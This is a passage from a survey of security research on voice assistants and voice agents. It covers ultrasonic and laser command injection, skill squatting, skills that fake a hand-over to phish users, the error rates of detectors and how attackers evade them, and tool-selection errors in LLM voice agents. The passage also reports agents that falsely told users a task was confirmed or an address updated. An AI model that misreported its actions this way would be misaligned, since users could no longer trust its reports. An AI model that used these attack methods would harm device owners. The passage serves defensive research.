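Increasing the power doesn't easily extend the range, because the attacker's loudspeaker distorts sound in the same way as the target's microphone and at high power starts to play the hidden command audibly. Sugawara and colleagues describe a later system that used 61 loudspeakers to reduce this leakage and reached 7.6 metres in open space. Air absorbs ultrasound and windows weaken it, so an attacker outside a house would have an even shorter range.

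Even a few objects on a table can block ultrasound in the air. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending the signal through the table from a small device hidden underneath. An earlier attack, SurfingAttack, also sent the signal through the table but did not correct for dispersion, in which different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, so a command becomes more distorted the further it goes. SUAD compensates for this distortion.

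Liu and colleagues tested six phones, ranging from a Samsung Galaxy S6 to an S24. The median success rate for waking the assistant was above 89.8% on every phone, compared with 74% at most for SurfingAttack. For complete commands such as "turn on camera", it was above 82.8%. Every attempt worked at distances up to 55 centimetres. The distance at which half the commands still worked ranged from 113 centimetres on fibreboard to 158 centimetres on wood. Loud background noise reduced the success rate at 50 centimetres from 100% to 82%, while objects on the table made little difference.

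These rates are high for recent hardware, but the attack requires a lot of preparation. Someone must hide the device under a table where the owner will put the phone down. The attacker also needs recordings of the owner's voice, because phones usually check who is saying the wake word. The researchers trained their system on the same table materials they used in the tests, so an unfamiliar table might give worse results.

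### Light through a window

Light travels much further than ultrasound. Sugawara and colleagues tested light-based attacks on 17 devices, including smart speakers, phones, a tablet, a security camera and a thermostat. An attack counted as successful only if the device recognised every word of four commands, three times in a row. All 17 devices met this standard when the light was aimed precisely from 30 centimetres away.

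The researchers then moved to long corridors and aimed by hand. With the stronger of two beams, 11 devices responded at 50 metres, the full length of the corridor. The phones were harder to control and responded only from 5 to 10 metres. With a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus responded at 110 metres, the full length of a longer corridor, so their maximum range is unknown.

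A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres but none at 27 metres. At 25 metres, it always recognised "open the garage door" but never "purchase a laser pointer". Fabric over the microphone and the beam's aim and focus may all have contributed to this abrupt drop with distance.

In the most realistic test, the researchers targeted a Google Home from the bell tower. The device stood upright by a fourth-floor window, and the weaker beam delivered the command through closed double glazing, at an angle, even though wind was shaking the laser. They ran this test at night for safety, but they ran the corridor tests under normal office lighting.

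Light also avoids some of the problems that defeat hidden sounds. Echoes in the room can't distort the command, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the recogniser. But the attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and careful aim. Closing a curtain or moving the speaker away from the window would keep the beam off the microphone. Covering the microphone with thick fabric might also work, though the researchers didn't test that.

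Each of the 17 devices had several microphones, and the laser hit only one. The assistants still acted on the command, so they did not require the other microphones to pick it up too.

### What an attack on a real home would take

| Attack | Longest successful range | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Voice Commands, no inside knowledge | 3.5 m | A loudspeaker near the device; a command clearly louder than the room |
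| Hidden Voice Commands, full knowledge | 0.5 m (only distance tested) | The recogniser's internal details; a quiet room |
| DolphinAttack | 1.75 m | An ultrasonic speaker with a clear path to the microphone |
| Light Commands | 110 m or more | A clear view of the microphone; precise aim |
| SUAD | 1.58 m on wood (half of commands) | A device under the table; recordings of the owner's voice |

The short ranges offer limited protection because the attacker doesn't have to be in the room. Carlini and colleagues note that a hidden command could come from a streaming video or an overhead speaker in an office. Ultrasound is harder to deliver this way because it generally needs special equipment near the target.

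For a recognised command to cause an unsafe activation, the device must also be connected to something valuable, and it may ask for a spoken PIN or an unlocked phone. The owner may notice the device light up or hear it reply. In their long-distance laser tests, Sugawara and colleagues counted correct recognition as success, whether or not a garage door was connected. They showed separately that recognised commands could open real locks and cars.

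All the results in this section come from researchers attacking equipment they controlled. They show that these attacks are possible, but not whether criminals have used them, or how often. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that criminals haven't, because a victim who found a door unlocked, or an unfamiliar entry in the assistant's history, might have no reason to suspect ultrasound or a laser.

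### Looking for traces in the signal

A device can check a sound for signs of an attack before acting on it. Wang, Kang and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, describe four systems that look for different signs:

- EarArray compares how strongly a sound reaches each of a device's microphones, because ultrasound weakens differently from speech.
- NormDetect models how the energy in normal speech is spread across time and frequency, and flags recordings that don't fit.
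- MicGuard looks for traces of the carrier, the inaudible signal that brings the command into the microphone.
- WaveGuard alters a recording slightly and transcribes it again. Normal speech usually gives the same transcript, while an adversarial example often gives a very different one.

The survey explains how these systems work but doesn't report their error rates. It warns that the first three depend on the device and the kind of attack signal, and may miss new attack methods. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) similarly criticizes detectors based on signal traces for giving unstable results across microphones.

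Researchers have measured the errors of WaveGuard and several other defences. The false rejects in the table include genuine speech that a defence either blocks or spoils.

| Defence | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues' classifier, on the kind of attack it was trained on | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The same classifier, on a stronger attack and on accented speech | 30.7% | 0.8% |
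| Carlini and colleagues' filter, mild setting | 26.6% (41.7% without it) | About 1 percentage point more |
| The same filter, strong setting | 7.5% (41.7% without it) | About 14 percentage points more |
| Void, tested by Wang, Yan and colleagues | 0–26%, depending on the attack | 23% |
| WaveGuard's best method, same testers | 0–70%, depending on the attack | Not reported |

The classifier learns to tell distorted commands from normal speech. The filter randomly removes part of every recording, because hidden commands are already close to unrecognisable and should fail before normal speech does. Its two settings trade off false accepts against false rejects. Void checks for signs that a sound came from a loudspeaker instead of a person. It blocked every example of Devil's Whisper but also rejected nearly a quarter of live human speech.

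Even very low false reject rates matter, because attacks are rare. If a household makes 20 requests a day and suffers one hidden attack a year, a detector with a false reject rate of 0.2% would block about 15 genuine requests for every attack. At Void's rate of 23%, it would block nearly 1,700.

Checking only privileged actions reduces the number of requests that are wrongly rejected. If a household unlocks its door by voice once a day, a detector that wrongly rejects 0.2% of requests would refuse the owner less than once a year. A detector that wrongly rejects 23% would refuse the owner about 84 times a year, and most people would probably turn it off.

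Liu and colleagues object that many detectors only raise an alarm, by which time the assistant may already have carried out the command. For privileged actions, a device could avoid this by waiting for the result of the check before acting.

### When attackers change their methods

A detector's error rate applies only to the attacks in its test set, and attackers can use others. Carlini and colleagues' classifier missed 0.2% of the distorted commands it had trained on, but 30.7% of commands made by an attacker with full knowledge of the recogniser. Those commands differed from the training data but were not designed to evade the classifier, so a deliberate attempt might have evaded it more often.

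WaveGuard had similar trouble. Its best method stopped all ten examples of an attack called SpecPatch and eight of ten from Devil's Whisper, but only three of ten from SMACK. WaveGuard slightly alters a recording to disrupt the small, fragile changes an attacker has made to it. SMACK instead changes how the words are spoken, and those changes remain after the recording is altered.

Stronger signals also made detection harder. Wang, Yan and colleagues tested WaveGuard on FakeBob, an attack on speaker verification, first as a digital file and then in a more powerful version meant to be played aloud. WaveGuard's best method stopped ten of ten attacks in the first test and seven of ten in the second, while its worst method fell from six to none. The extra power didn't help FakeBob against commercial assistants because it made the recordings too noisy for them to accept.

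Some attackers have adapted to ordinary audio compression, which discards detail that people don't notice and so might remove hidden changes too. Wang, Kang and colleagues report that newer attacks can survive it, and conclude that routine compression offers limited protection. Developers can also train a recogniser on adversarial examples to make it more resistant to them. In one case that Wang, Yan and colleagues describe, this made attacks less successful, but it also made the recogniser worse at recognising clean speech and took more than ten times as long as normal training.

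Comparing the signals from a device's microphones would have caught the laser attacks as the researchers carried them out, since the beam reached only one microphone. Sugawara and colleagues point out that an attacker could evade this check by lighting up all the microphones at once. They showed that a beam wide enough to cover a whole Google Home could control it from about 10 metres, but they didn't test this against a device that compares its microphones.

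Other defences disrupt the attack rather than detect it. Liu and colleagues had a phone continuously play an inaudible signal that garbles ultrasonic commands by combining with them inside the microphone. This blocked more than 98% of SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack attempts, and the phone still responded normally to audible speech. But all three attacks were designed without this defence in mind, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

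Better hardware could remove the weakness itself. Sugawara and colleagues suggest a barrier in front of the microphone's diaphragm that blocks light but lets sound travel around it. They found existing microphone designs with suitable plates or shutters, mostly meant to protect against sudden pressure changes. The barrier would have to block infrared and ultraviolet as well as visible light, and it would not protect speakers already in use.

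## Matching a request to the wrong skill

Skill squatting is the use of a confusable name to divert spoken requests, and it doesn't require altering the audio. By late 2017, outside developers had published nearly 20,000 skills for Alexa, many with similar names, and Alexa had to choose between them from a few spoken words.

### How the assistants chose

To open a skill by name, a user said the wake word, a trigger phrase and the skill's invocation name. In "Hey Google, talk to personal chef", the trigger phrase is "talk to" and the invocation name is "personal chef". The invocation name can differ from the name in the store, so users opened a skill listed as "Scryb" by saying "scribe". They could also leave the name out and ask, for example, whether it would rain tomorrow. According to *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2019), the assistant looked first for a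 skill made by its own provider and tried third-party skills only if it found none.

Until April 2017, Alexa customers had to enable a skill in their account before using it, much as they would install a phone app. After that, they only had to say its name, as Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) note in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*. The change removed a step at which customers might have noticed who had made the skill.

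The spoken name alone now had to identify the skill, and it was often not enough. *Dangerous Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2019) found 66 skills in the Alexa store called "cat facts", five called "cat fact" and 11 more with those words somewhere in the name. Amazon had not published how Alexa chose among skills with identical names, and the choice looked random. Google refused duplicate names. When names overlapped, both assistants chose the longest one that matched, so "tell me funny cat facts" opened "funny cat facts" rather than "cat facts".

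Choosing the longest match makes sense if every developer is honest, because the longer name is more specific. But if someone registers a popular skill's name with an extra word, their skill gets priority whenever a user happens to say that word.

Fuzzy matching had a similar weakness. If Alexa transcribed a skill's name slightly wrong, it still opened the right skill, but only if no other skill had registered the wrong version.

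### Errors that repeat

An attacker can plan to exploit a transcription error only if it happens reliably. To measure how consistent Alexa's errors were, Kumar and colleagues sent it recordings of 188 single words by 60 speakers from six US dialect regions, repeating each recording 50 times. Alexa transcribed 69% of them correctly. Many of its errors varied, and it transcribed "unadvised" in 147 different ways. But it got 24 of the words wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. For example, "coal" became "call" and "boil" became "Boyle".

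Eight of these 24 errors involved words that sound identical, such as "sail" and "sale". In ten others, the two words differed by a single sound. The researchers could not explain three, including "mill" transcribed as "no".

They then registered pairs of skills in a private test environment, one named after the original word and the other after its usual error. They chose the pairs using half of the speakers and tested them on the other half. The wrong skill opened at least once in 25 of the 27 pairs, and more than half the time in 18. Requests for "Coal" always opened "Call", but requests for "Boil" never opened "Boyle". Single words give a recogniser little context, and the test involved no real customers, so these rates don't predict how many people an attacker would reach.

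Some errors mainly affected one group of speakers. Requests for "Fade" went to "Feed" 59% of the time for people from the Mid-Atlantic region, compared with 15% overall. A developer who tests a name only on colleagues with similar accents could easily miss such an error.

The public store already contained 381 pairs of skills with confusable names. One pair was "Phish Geek", about the band Phish, and "Fish Geek", about fish. A music fan complained in a review that the skill had said things like "Some fish have fangs!" Kumar and colleagues found no clear evidence that any developer had chosen a confusing name on purpose.

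### Polite requests

A voice assistant can also transcribe every word correctly and still send the request to the wrong skill. Zhang, Mi and colleagues surveyed 105 Echo owners and 51 Google Home owners, and more than 85% had opened skills with natural phrases such as "open Sleep Sounds please". The multiple-choice answers may have suggested some of these phrases, but when participants wrote their own examples, half of the Echo owners and 41% of the Google Home owners used "please" at least once. About 28% of all participants said they had opened a skill they didn't want.

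The researchers chose ten skills from each store and created rivals whose names added one common word. When a request included the added word, Alexa opened the rival instead of the original for all ten skills with "please", "the" or "app", and for seven with "my". Only "app" worked on Google's assistant. However, misspelled versions of "please" and "my" worked there for all ten skills, because Google's filter checked how the names were spelled rather than how they sounded.

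Similar-sounding names were a bigger problem for Alexa than for Google. In a quiet room, 20 volunteers each read aloud the names of 100 skills from each store, twice. For the average volunteer, Alexa got 45 names wrong both times and Google's assistant got six wrong. The team's 2018 preprint, *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, had reported 31 and six with only five volunteers, so Alexa's figure seems to depend a good deal on who is speaking. The researchers then registered rival skills under some of the wrong transcriptions, and more than half of these skills opened every time.

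### Slips of the tongue

People also say the wrong word. A customer who wants "The True Bank Skill" might ask for "The Truth Bank Skill", and even a perfect recogniser would transcribe the wrong name. *Life after Speech Recognition* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that most people make between seven and 22 verbal slips a day.

LipFuzzer is a tool for finding slips of speech that would change the matched skill or intent. Fuzzing means testing software with many altered inputs. Random alterations would produce far too many phrases to test, so LipFuzzer uses statistical models of how people misspeak, covering pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar. It then delivers the altered requests in a synthetic voice to keep recognition errors from affecting the results.

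LipFuzzer flagged 26,790 of 32,892 Alexa skills and 2,295 of 2,328 Google ones as potentially vulnerable. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged skills and confirmed the problem in about 71% of the Alexa ones and 29% of the Google ones. If the samples were representative, about 58% of all the Alexa skills and 29% of all the Google ones were vulnerable. A skill counts as vulnerable if at least one likely slip causes a wrong match, so the share of actual requests that go wrong would be much lower.

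Google always applied fuzzy matching, while Alexa tolerated almost no variation in a skill's name until the customer had installed the skill. This difference may be one reason why fewer of Google's flagged skills failed the check, since Google can correct an error in a name when no other skill is registered under the incorrect version.

### A month in the Alexa store

Zhang, Mi and colleagues tested whether real customers would open the wrong skill by publishing four imitations of "Sleep and Relaxation Sounds". The original was the most reviewed skill in the store and opened when users asked for "sleep sounds". The imitations played soothing sounds and didn't collect private information. In a month, 2,699 people used them and sent 21,308 commands.

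Some of those people may have wanted the new skills, so the researchers published a fifth skill as a control, with a name people were unlikely to say by accident. The detailed results cover three weeks.

| Invocation name | Users | Requests the skill didn't understand, per user | Sessions abandoned at once, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep sounds please | 325 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| soothing sleep sounds | 294 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
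| the sleep sounds | 144 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| sleep sounds | 109 | 1.59 | 0.51 |
| incredible fast sleep (control) | 200 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Users of the four imitations quit immediately five to 12 times as often as users of the control. More than a fifth of the requests that the imitations didn't understand were for sounds that only the original offered. Both results suggest that many people had meant to open the original. The imitation with exactly the same name as the original attracted the fewest users, perhaps because Alexa had to choose between two identical names, whereas "sleep sounds please" was the longest match for anyone who said "please".

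The researchers couldn't see how many people in total had asked for the original skill, so the experiment doesn't show what share of that skill's users an imitator could take.

### Skills that pretend to hand over control

While a skill was running, both assistants sent it almost everything the user said. Many users didn't realise this. In the survey, about a quarter of respondents had tried to open a second skill while the first was running, and about half had tried to change the volume. People using the sleep skills asked those skills to switch off the television and read the news.

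When a user said "stop" or "cancel", Alexa passed the command to the running skill and relied on the skill to end itself. Only "exit" forced the skill to close. Among Alexa users in the survey, 91% had used "stop" to end a skill and 14% had used "exit".

A malicious skill could exploit this by saying "goodbye" and continuing to run, or by claiming that another skill had opened and asking for the user's details in its name. The researchers built a test skill that stayed active after it seemed to end, for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google's assistant. In the 9,582 requests they examined from their published skills, users tried to open another skill 52 times and to end the current one 485 times, so about one request in 18 gave an opportunity for this deception. The published skills never used it.

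Users had little chance of noticing. In the survey, 78% didn't rely mainly on the device's light to tell whether a skill had ended, and most went by a spoken goodbye or silence. Even the light wouldn't have identified an impostor, because it shows what the Echo is doing but not which skill is running (Major, Huang and colleagues, *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, 2019).

Google's assistant gave more warning. It announced each skill with a set phrase and a special sound, and it spoke in a different voice from the skills. But the researchers imitated these signals, and their participants couldn't tell the imitations from the real ones. Any audio signal has this weakness if a skill can play similar audio through the same loudspeaker.

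### What a wrong match can lead to

If a voice assistant opened a rival skill instead of the lock maker's, the rival would receive the words "unlock the front door" but could not operate the lock unless the owner had given it access to the lock maker's account. The wrong skill could still cause harm by doing nothing, as in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' example of a misdirected request to close a garage door, which leaves the garage open.

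The greater risk is that the user tells the wrong skill something valuable. Ordinary skills ask for phone numbers and home addresses, so a similar question from an impostor might not seem odd. Kumar and colleagues built a phishing attack in their test environment that impersonated the American Express skill. Phishing tricks people into giving up passwords or similar information. An attacker who got a password this way could later make payments that the owner never requested.

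### Checking names before publication

A store can compare each new name with the existing ones and refuse those that sound too similar. Zhang, Mi and colleagues built a scanner that makes this comparison using a phonetic distance similar to the one used for wake words. It also adds common words such as "my" and "please" to each name and compares the results. Of 19,670 third-party Alexa skills, it flagged 4,718 (24%) as having at least one competing name. Excluding identical spellings, it flagged 2,630 (13%).

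Most of these were probably innocent, since many developers had made similar collections of facts. A few looked deliberate, such as a skill with the invocation name "me a dog fact", which makes little sense except to catch people saying "tell me a dog fact" to the popular skill "dog fact".

The scanner also misses many real confusions. It flagged names up to a distance of 1 apart, but the names that Alexa and Google's assistant confused in the researchers' own experiments were 1.8 apart for synthetic voices and 3.4 for human ones. A higher limit would catch more of these but also flag more harmless names. A general measure of similarity also can't predict errors that affect only one dialect, or confusions between words as different as "mill" and "no".

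Even with a perfect scanner, a store would still have to decide which of two similar names to allow. In *SkillFence*, Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022) counted 8,978 Alexa skills that shared an invocation phrase with at least one other skill. If a store gives each phrase to whoever registers it first, a stranger can claim a well-known company's name. *SkillFence* reports that this happened on Google Home, where outside developers took phrases close to the names of Lyft and Papa John's.

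### Detecting a false hand-over

Zhang, Mi and colleagues also designed a detector for skills that impersonate the assistant or another skill. One part compares a skill's replies with phrases that only the assistant should use. The other uses the request's wording, the running skill's last reply and that skill's store description to infer whether the user is trying to talk to the assistant instead of the skill.

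The detector caught all 25 attacks that the researchers constructed. In 9,582 requests from their published skills, it flagged 341 as attempts to leave the skill, and 326 of those flags were correct. The other 15 were false alarms, few enough for everyday use. But nobody had labelled all the requests by hand, so the number of attempts it missed is unknown.

The detector's threshold for suspicious replies, 0.8 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, left little room for error. The researchers chose it because the highest-scoring honest reply scored 0.79 and the lowest-scoring imitation scored 0.83. A larger collection of replies could easily close that gap, and the researchers acknowledged that attackers who knew about the detector might evade it. The detector also does nothing about a skill that opens by mistake and then simply asks its own questions.

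### Evidence from a person's other accounts

If two skills' names sound identical, better speech recognition can't reveal which one the user meant. SkillFence, a browser extension that Hooda and colleagues developed for Alexa customers, uses their website visits and phone apps as evidence instead. For example, someone who regularly visits Fitbit's website or has its app probably means Fitbit, not a skill called "Phitbit", when they say "open Fitbit".

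SkillFence checks the customer's browsing history and Android apps, and matches them to skills. Because an impostor can copy a skill's description, SkillFence treats a skill as genuine only if the company's own website links to that skill's page in the Alexa store. It then enables the genuine skill and disables others with similar names. This worked because Alexa prioritized enabled skills over disabled ones. In tests with similar-sounding names, Alexa opened the wrong skill in 30 of 106 attempts with synthetic speech and 13 of 48 with human recordings. When the researchers enabled the intended skill and disabled its rival, Alexa never opened the wrong one.

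The results were less clear-cut with data from 116 Alexa customers. SkillFence left about 20% of the potentially confusing skills available (false accepts) and disabled about 9% of the skills that people actually needed (false rejects). When the researchers requested every skill the customers used, SkillFence reduced the number of wrong skills that opened from 23 to 6 and increased the number of correct ones from 194 to 251.

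All six remaining errors involved skills that SkillFence couldn't identify, either because the company's website had no link or because the customer had no relevant browsing history or apps. The researchers found links for only 474 of the 3,659 skills that connect to a customer's account with another service. They also added entries by hand for 72 of the 162 skills in the customer data, and SkillFence would probably have done worse without them. SkillFence offers little protection to someone trying a service for the first time. Its initial set-up took about an hour because Alexa had no way to disable many skills at once.

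### What Amazon and Google changed

Zhang, Mi and colleagues reported their findings to both companies in February 2018. Three months later, Amazon had begun to detect empty recordings, which a skill could use to pretend it had ended, but it still had no defence against confusing names.

By 2022, Amazon's rules prohibited duplicate names, and human reviewers checked new skills. Hooda and colleagues tested the review process by submitting a skill called "PhitBit", which they never released to the public. During one review, Amazon's staff rejected it because their request to open it had gone to the real Fitbit skill. After a later submission, the request reached PhitBit and Amazon approved it, even though its staff had already seen the two skills confused.

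*A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (Li, Kim and Sy, 2021) describes a study in which researchers got hundreds of rule-breaking skills through Amazon's review, partly because reviewers interpreted the rules differently. Stricter reviewers would not have solved the problem entirely, because a skill runs on its developer's own server and the developer can change what it does after approval.

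Google shut down Conversational Actions, its equivalent of third-party Alexa skills, in June 2023, so attackers can no longer register a confusing name there. Amazon still documents how to build named skills, but the language model in Alexa+ can also choose a service that the customer hasn't named. The error rates from 2018 aren't reliable estimates for Alexa+, because both the speech recognition and the way it chooses a service have changed.

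Confusing names probably matter less in the new design, since a language model can use the rest of the conversation to work out whether the customer means a band or a fish. But context won't help much if two services offer to book a taxi and one of them is dishonest. The assistant still has to know which company the customer trusts, and evidence such as an existing account would be as useful to Alexa+ as it was to SkillFence. Mistakes may do more harm now that Alexa+ can make purchases, and dishonest developers can still influence the choice with misleading tool descriptions.

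## How language models choose the wrong tool or argument

A language model chooses tools based on their descriptions, so people can phrase requests in ways developers didn't anticipate. This also means developers can no longer list in advance which phrases will lead to which action.

### From a request to a tool call

Each tool has a document giving its name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. An agent with few tools can show the model all of these documents at once, but this is harder for an assistant like Alexa+, which Amazon says works across tens of thousands of services and devices. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution in which the system retrieves a shortlist of tools and the model chooses from it.

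To build the shortlist, one encoder turns the request q into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each tool document d. The system keeps the k documents that score highest for similarity:

shortlist(q) = the k documents with the highest Sim(f(q), g(d))

Here f and g are the two encoders, and Sim is a measure like cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The model reads the request and the shortlist, then picks a tool. It fills in the arguments from the conversation and outputs the tool call, which ordinary software runs.

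If the right tool isn't on the shortlist, the model can't choose it. The formula also returns k documents however badly they fit, because it ranks them against each other and sets no minimum score. The model therefore has to recognise when none of the tools is suitable.

Some systems combine the older fixed command lists with language models. Home Assistant, an open-source home-control program, tries a fixed list of commands first and sends a language model only what the list can't handle, according to its *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025). "Turn on the kitchen light" matches the list, while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" can go to the model. Home Assistant chose this order mainly for speed, but the order also keeps routine commands predictable. After a briefing from Google, Gizmodo reported that chatbots tend to overthink simple jobs such as switching lights on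 and off.

One successful test is weak evidence that a voice system will handle the same request correctly again, because results can vary between runs. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems on simulated calls about flights, healthcare staffing and IT support, repeating the calls several times. To pass on accuracy, a system had to leave the database exactly right, stay faithful to the facts and policies, and speak key details correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between a system's best-case score (passing at least once) and its reliable score (passing every time) was 0.44.

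### Errors in cars, homes and wearables

In *Audio2Tool*, Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues (2026) created about 30,000 requests for 152 functions of cars, homes and wearable devices. They used synthetic voices modelled on speakers with various accents, and added noise such as engines and rain. The table shows results for Qwen-3-Omni-30B, which chose the right tool more often than any other audio language model in the study.

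| Type of request | Example | Right tool | Right tool and every argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Open the trunk" | 92.4% | 92.4% (no arguments) |
| With a value | "Set the temperature to 72" | 84.6% | 15.6% |
| Several actions | "Defrost the windshield and find a charger" | 74.7% | 28.6% |
| Implied | "I'm freezing" | 33.4% | 11.3% |
| Buried in long speech | A request among irrelevant talk | 90.6% | 36.0% |
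| Corrected | "Set an alarm for 7... wait, make it 8" | 81.5% | 24.8% |
| Conversation | A request spread over 4–8 turns | 54.6% | 16.3% |
| Competing speaker | One person says "Navigate home", another "Set temperature to 72" | 41.7% | 12.4% |

The model did well on direct commands but badly on implied ones. Some of the choices counted as wrong may have been reasonable, since a person who says "I'm freezing" in a car might be happy with either a warmer cabin or a heated seat.

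The last column probably understates how well the models perform, because the scoring compares each call with a single reference answer and may count harmless differences in how a value is written as errors. Mishearing can't be the main cause of the low scores, since even the best text-only model, given the exact words of requests such as "Set the temperature to 72", got everything right only 12.3% of the time.

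Competing speech was difficult for every system. The best one combined a separate speech recogniser, Whisper, with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and it chose the right tool 50.5% of the time. The scores don't separate cases where a system obeyed the wrong speaker from other failures. All the models in the study were open and had at most about 30 billion parameters, so the leading commercial systems may do better.

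### How much accuracy speech costs

Pahwa and colleagues also found that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right tool less often when given Whisper's transcript of a request instead of the true text. The drop was 7.5 to 13.6 percentage points, depending on the type of request.

*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses after converting existing text tests into speech and giving three models both versions. On customer-support tasks, speech lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for Qwen3-Omni, 2.6 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and 4.8 for GPT-Realtime-1.5. Transcribing the speech first was slightly better for one model and slightly worse for the other two. Accuracy fell much more, by about 15 to 25 points, when the researchers rewrote the requests to be ambiguous, even though the models were reading text.

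In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger gap on 278 customer-service tasks. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text, while voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31–51% with clear speech. But GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, while a voice agent has to reply almost at once. GPT-4.1, a text model without that reasoning step, completed 54%, three points more than the best voice agent, so much of the gap seems to come from weaker reasoning rather than from speech itself.

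Noise, accents and interruptions reduced the voice agents' success to 26–38%. In the retail tasks, accents alone lowered the success of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by only one. The accents were synthetic, so these figures only roughly indicate how the agents would perform with real speakers.

*Talk2Agent* (2026) separates the effect of spoken phrasing from that of transcription errors. One agent completed 40.75% of 60 tasks from the original text, 36.39% when the text was written as someone would say it, and 24.20% when it was given a transcript from the Parakeet speech recogniser. Software that tried to repair transcripts from two other recognisers raised another agent's scores by less than one point.

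Developers report more encouraging results from their own tests. *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that an audio language model called tools about as accurately from Chinese speech as a text-only model did from text. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) reports 80.4% on one speech test, compared with 83.1% for a text-only model. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports that a newer model completed 82.0% of tasks in an adapted version of τ-Voice. In that version, the two sides took turns instead of listening and speaking at once, so the score isn't comparable with the 31–51% above.

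### A valid call with one wrong detail

Laskar and colleagues examined cases in which a model made the correct call from text but failed when it received the same request as speech.

| What went wrong | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value in an argument | 57.2% | 54.3% | 39.5% |
| Wrong decision about whether to use a tool | 25.8% | 37.4% | 30.4% |
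| Wrong tool | 11.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Missing or invalid argument | 5.2% | 2.8% | 14.6% |

Models also often supply wrong values when they receive text. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated phone calls in text, and only 53 of its 490 scenarios included garbled or split speech. Six of the seven models earned 82–89% of the available points for choosing the right operation, but only 65–78% for supplying the right values.

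Suppose someone says "Send Dan fifteen dollars" and the recogniser writes "fifty". The model chooses the payment tool, enters Dan as the recipient and 50 as the amount, and outputs a valid call. If Dan is in the contact list and the account holds at least $50, Dan receives $35 too much. The mistake would barely change overall transcription accuracy. Bogavelli and colleagues similarly note that a confirmation code with one wrong character is useless even when the transcript's word error rate is nearly perfect.

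Automatic checks would catch some errors of this kind but not others:

| Check | "Fifteen" becomes "fifty" | "Dan" becomes "Stan" | One wrong digit in a card number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields and data types | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Lookup in existing records | Misses it | Catches it if there is no Stan in the contacts | Catches it if the customer's cards are on file |
| Check digit | Not applicable | Not applicable | Catches it |
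| Comparison with past payments | Catches it if $50 is unusual for Dan | Catches it if Stan has never been paid before | Not applicable |
| Second speech recogniser | Catches it if the transcripts differ | Catches it if the transcripts differ | Catches it if the transcripts differ |

Lookups and check digits catch errors because a correct value must match a record or rule the system already has. But no database records how much the user meant to send Dan, so an error in the amount can pass every check except a comparison with past payments or with a transcript from a second recogniser, which may make the same mistake.

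A check that catches an error helps only if the agent reports it. Mishra and colleagues describe a courier's agent that submits a garbled tracking number, receives an error and tells the caller that everything is confirmed. Ray and colleagues observed an agent that told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 made 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls without saying anything to the caller first, so the caller had no chance to object to a wrong value.

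### Acting when it should have asked

Some requests don't contain enough information for any correct tool call. Laskar and colleagues tested whether models avoid unnecessary tool calls by mixing requests that needed a tool with others that the model should answer directly or respond to with a question. Qwen3-Omni recognised 92.7% of the requests that needed a tool but only 43.9% of those that didn't. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was more balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%.

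Research on text agents shows a similar bias towards acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a finding from Noisy-ToolBench that agents tend to invent missing arguments instead of asking for them. It also cites a study in which ten language models asked too few questions, especially as conversations grew longer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the problem partly to training, which mostly teaches models to answer questions rather than judge when to ask one.

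A test that checks only the final result can hide guessing, because a lucky guess counts as a success. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents received first-person camera images and ambiguous requests to select items on websites. Reviewers examined 78 successful runs by four models. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while the request still had at least two possible interpretations that would have led to different choices. In only three runs, the agent asked a question and received an answer that resolved the ambiguity. An agent that guesses when buying something will sometimes buy the wrong item.

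When instructions are ambiguous, an agent's ability to ask questions can matter more than its skill at carrying out tasks. *AmbiBench* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps. One agent, AutoGLM, completed 65.2% of tasks when the instructions were detailed but none when they were ambiguous, because it had no way to ask for clarification. Another agent, Fairy, was worse at carrying out instructions but did better on the ambiguous tasks because it could ask questions.

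A well-calibrated agent asks for clarification when a request is unclear and otherwise proceeds. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested both behaviors on data-science tasks. When told to ask sparingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for clarification on roughly 94% of the tasks that didn't specify what to predict and on none of the clear ones. But a model that notices one kind of ambiguity can't be relied on to notice another. When the missing detail was how to measure success, most agents rarely asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on about 5% of those tasks and GPT-5.4 on almost none.

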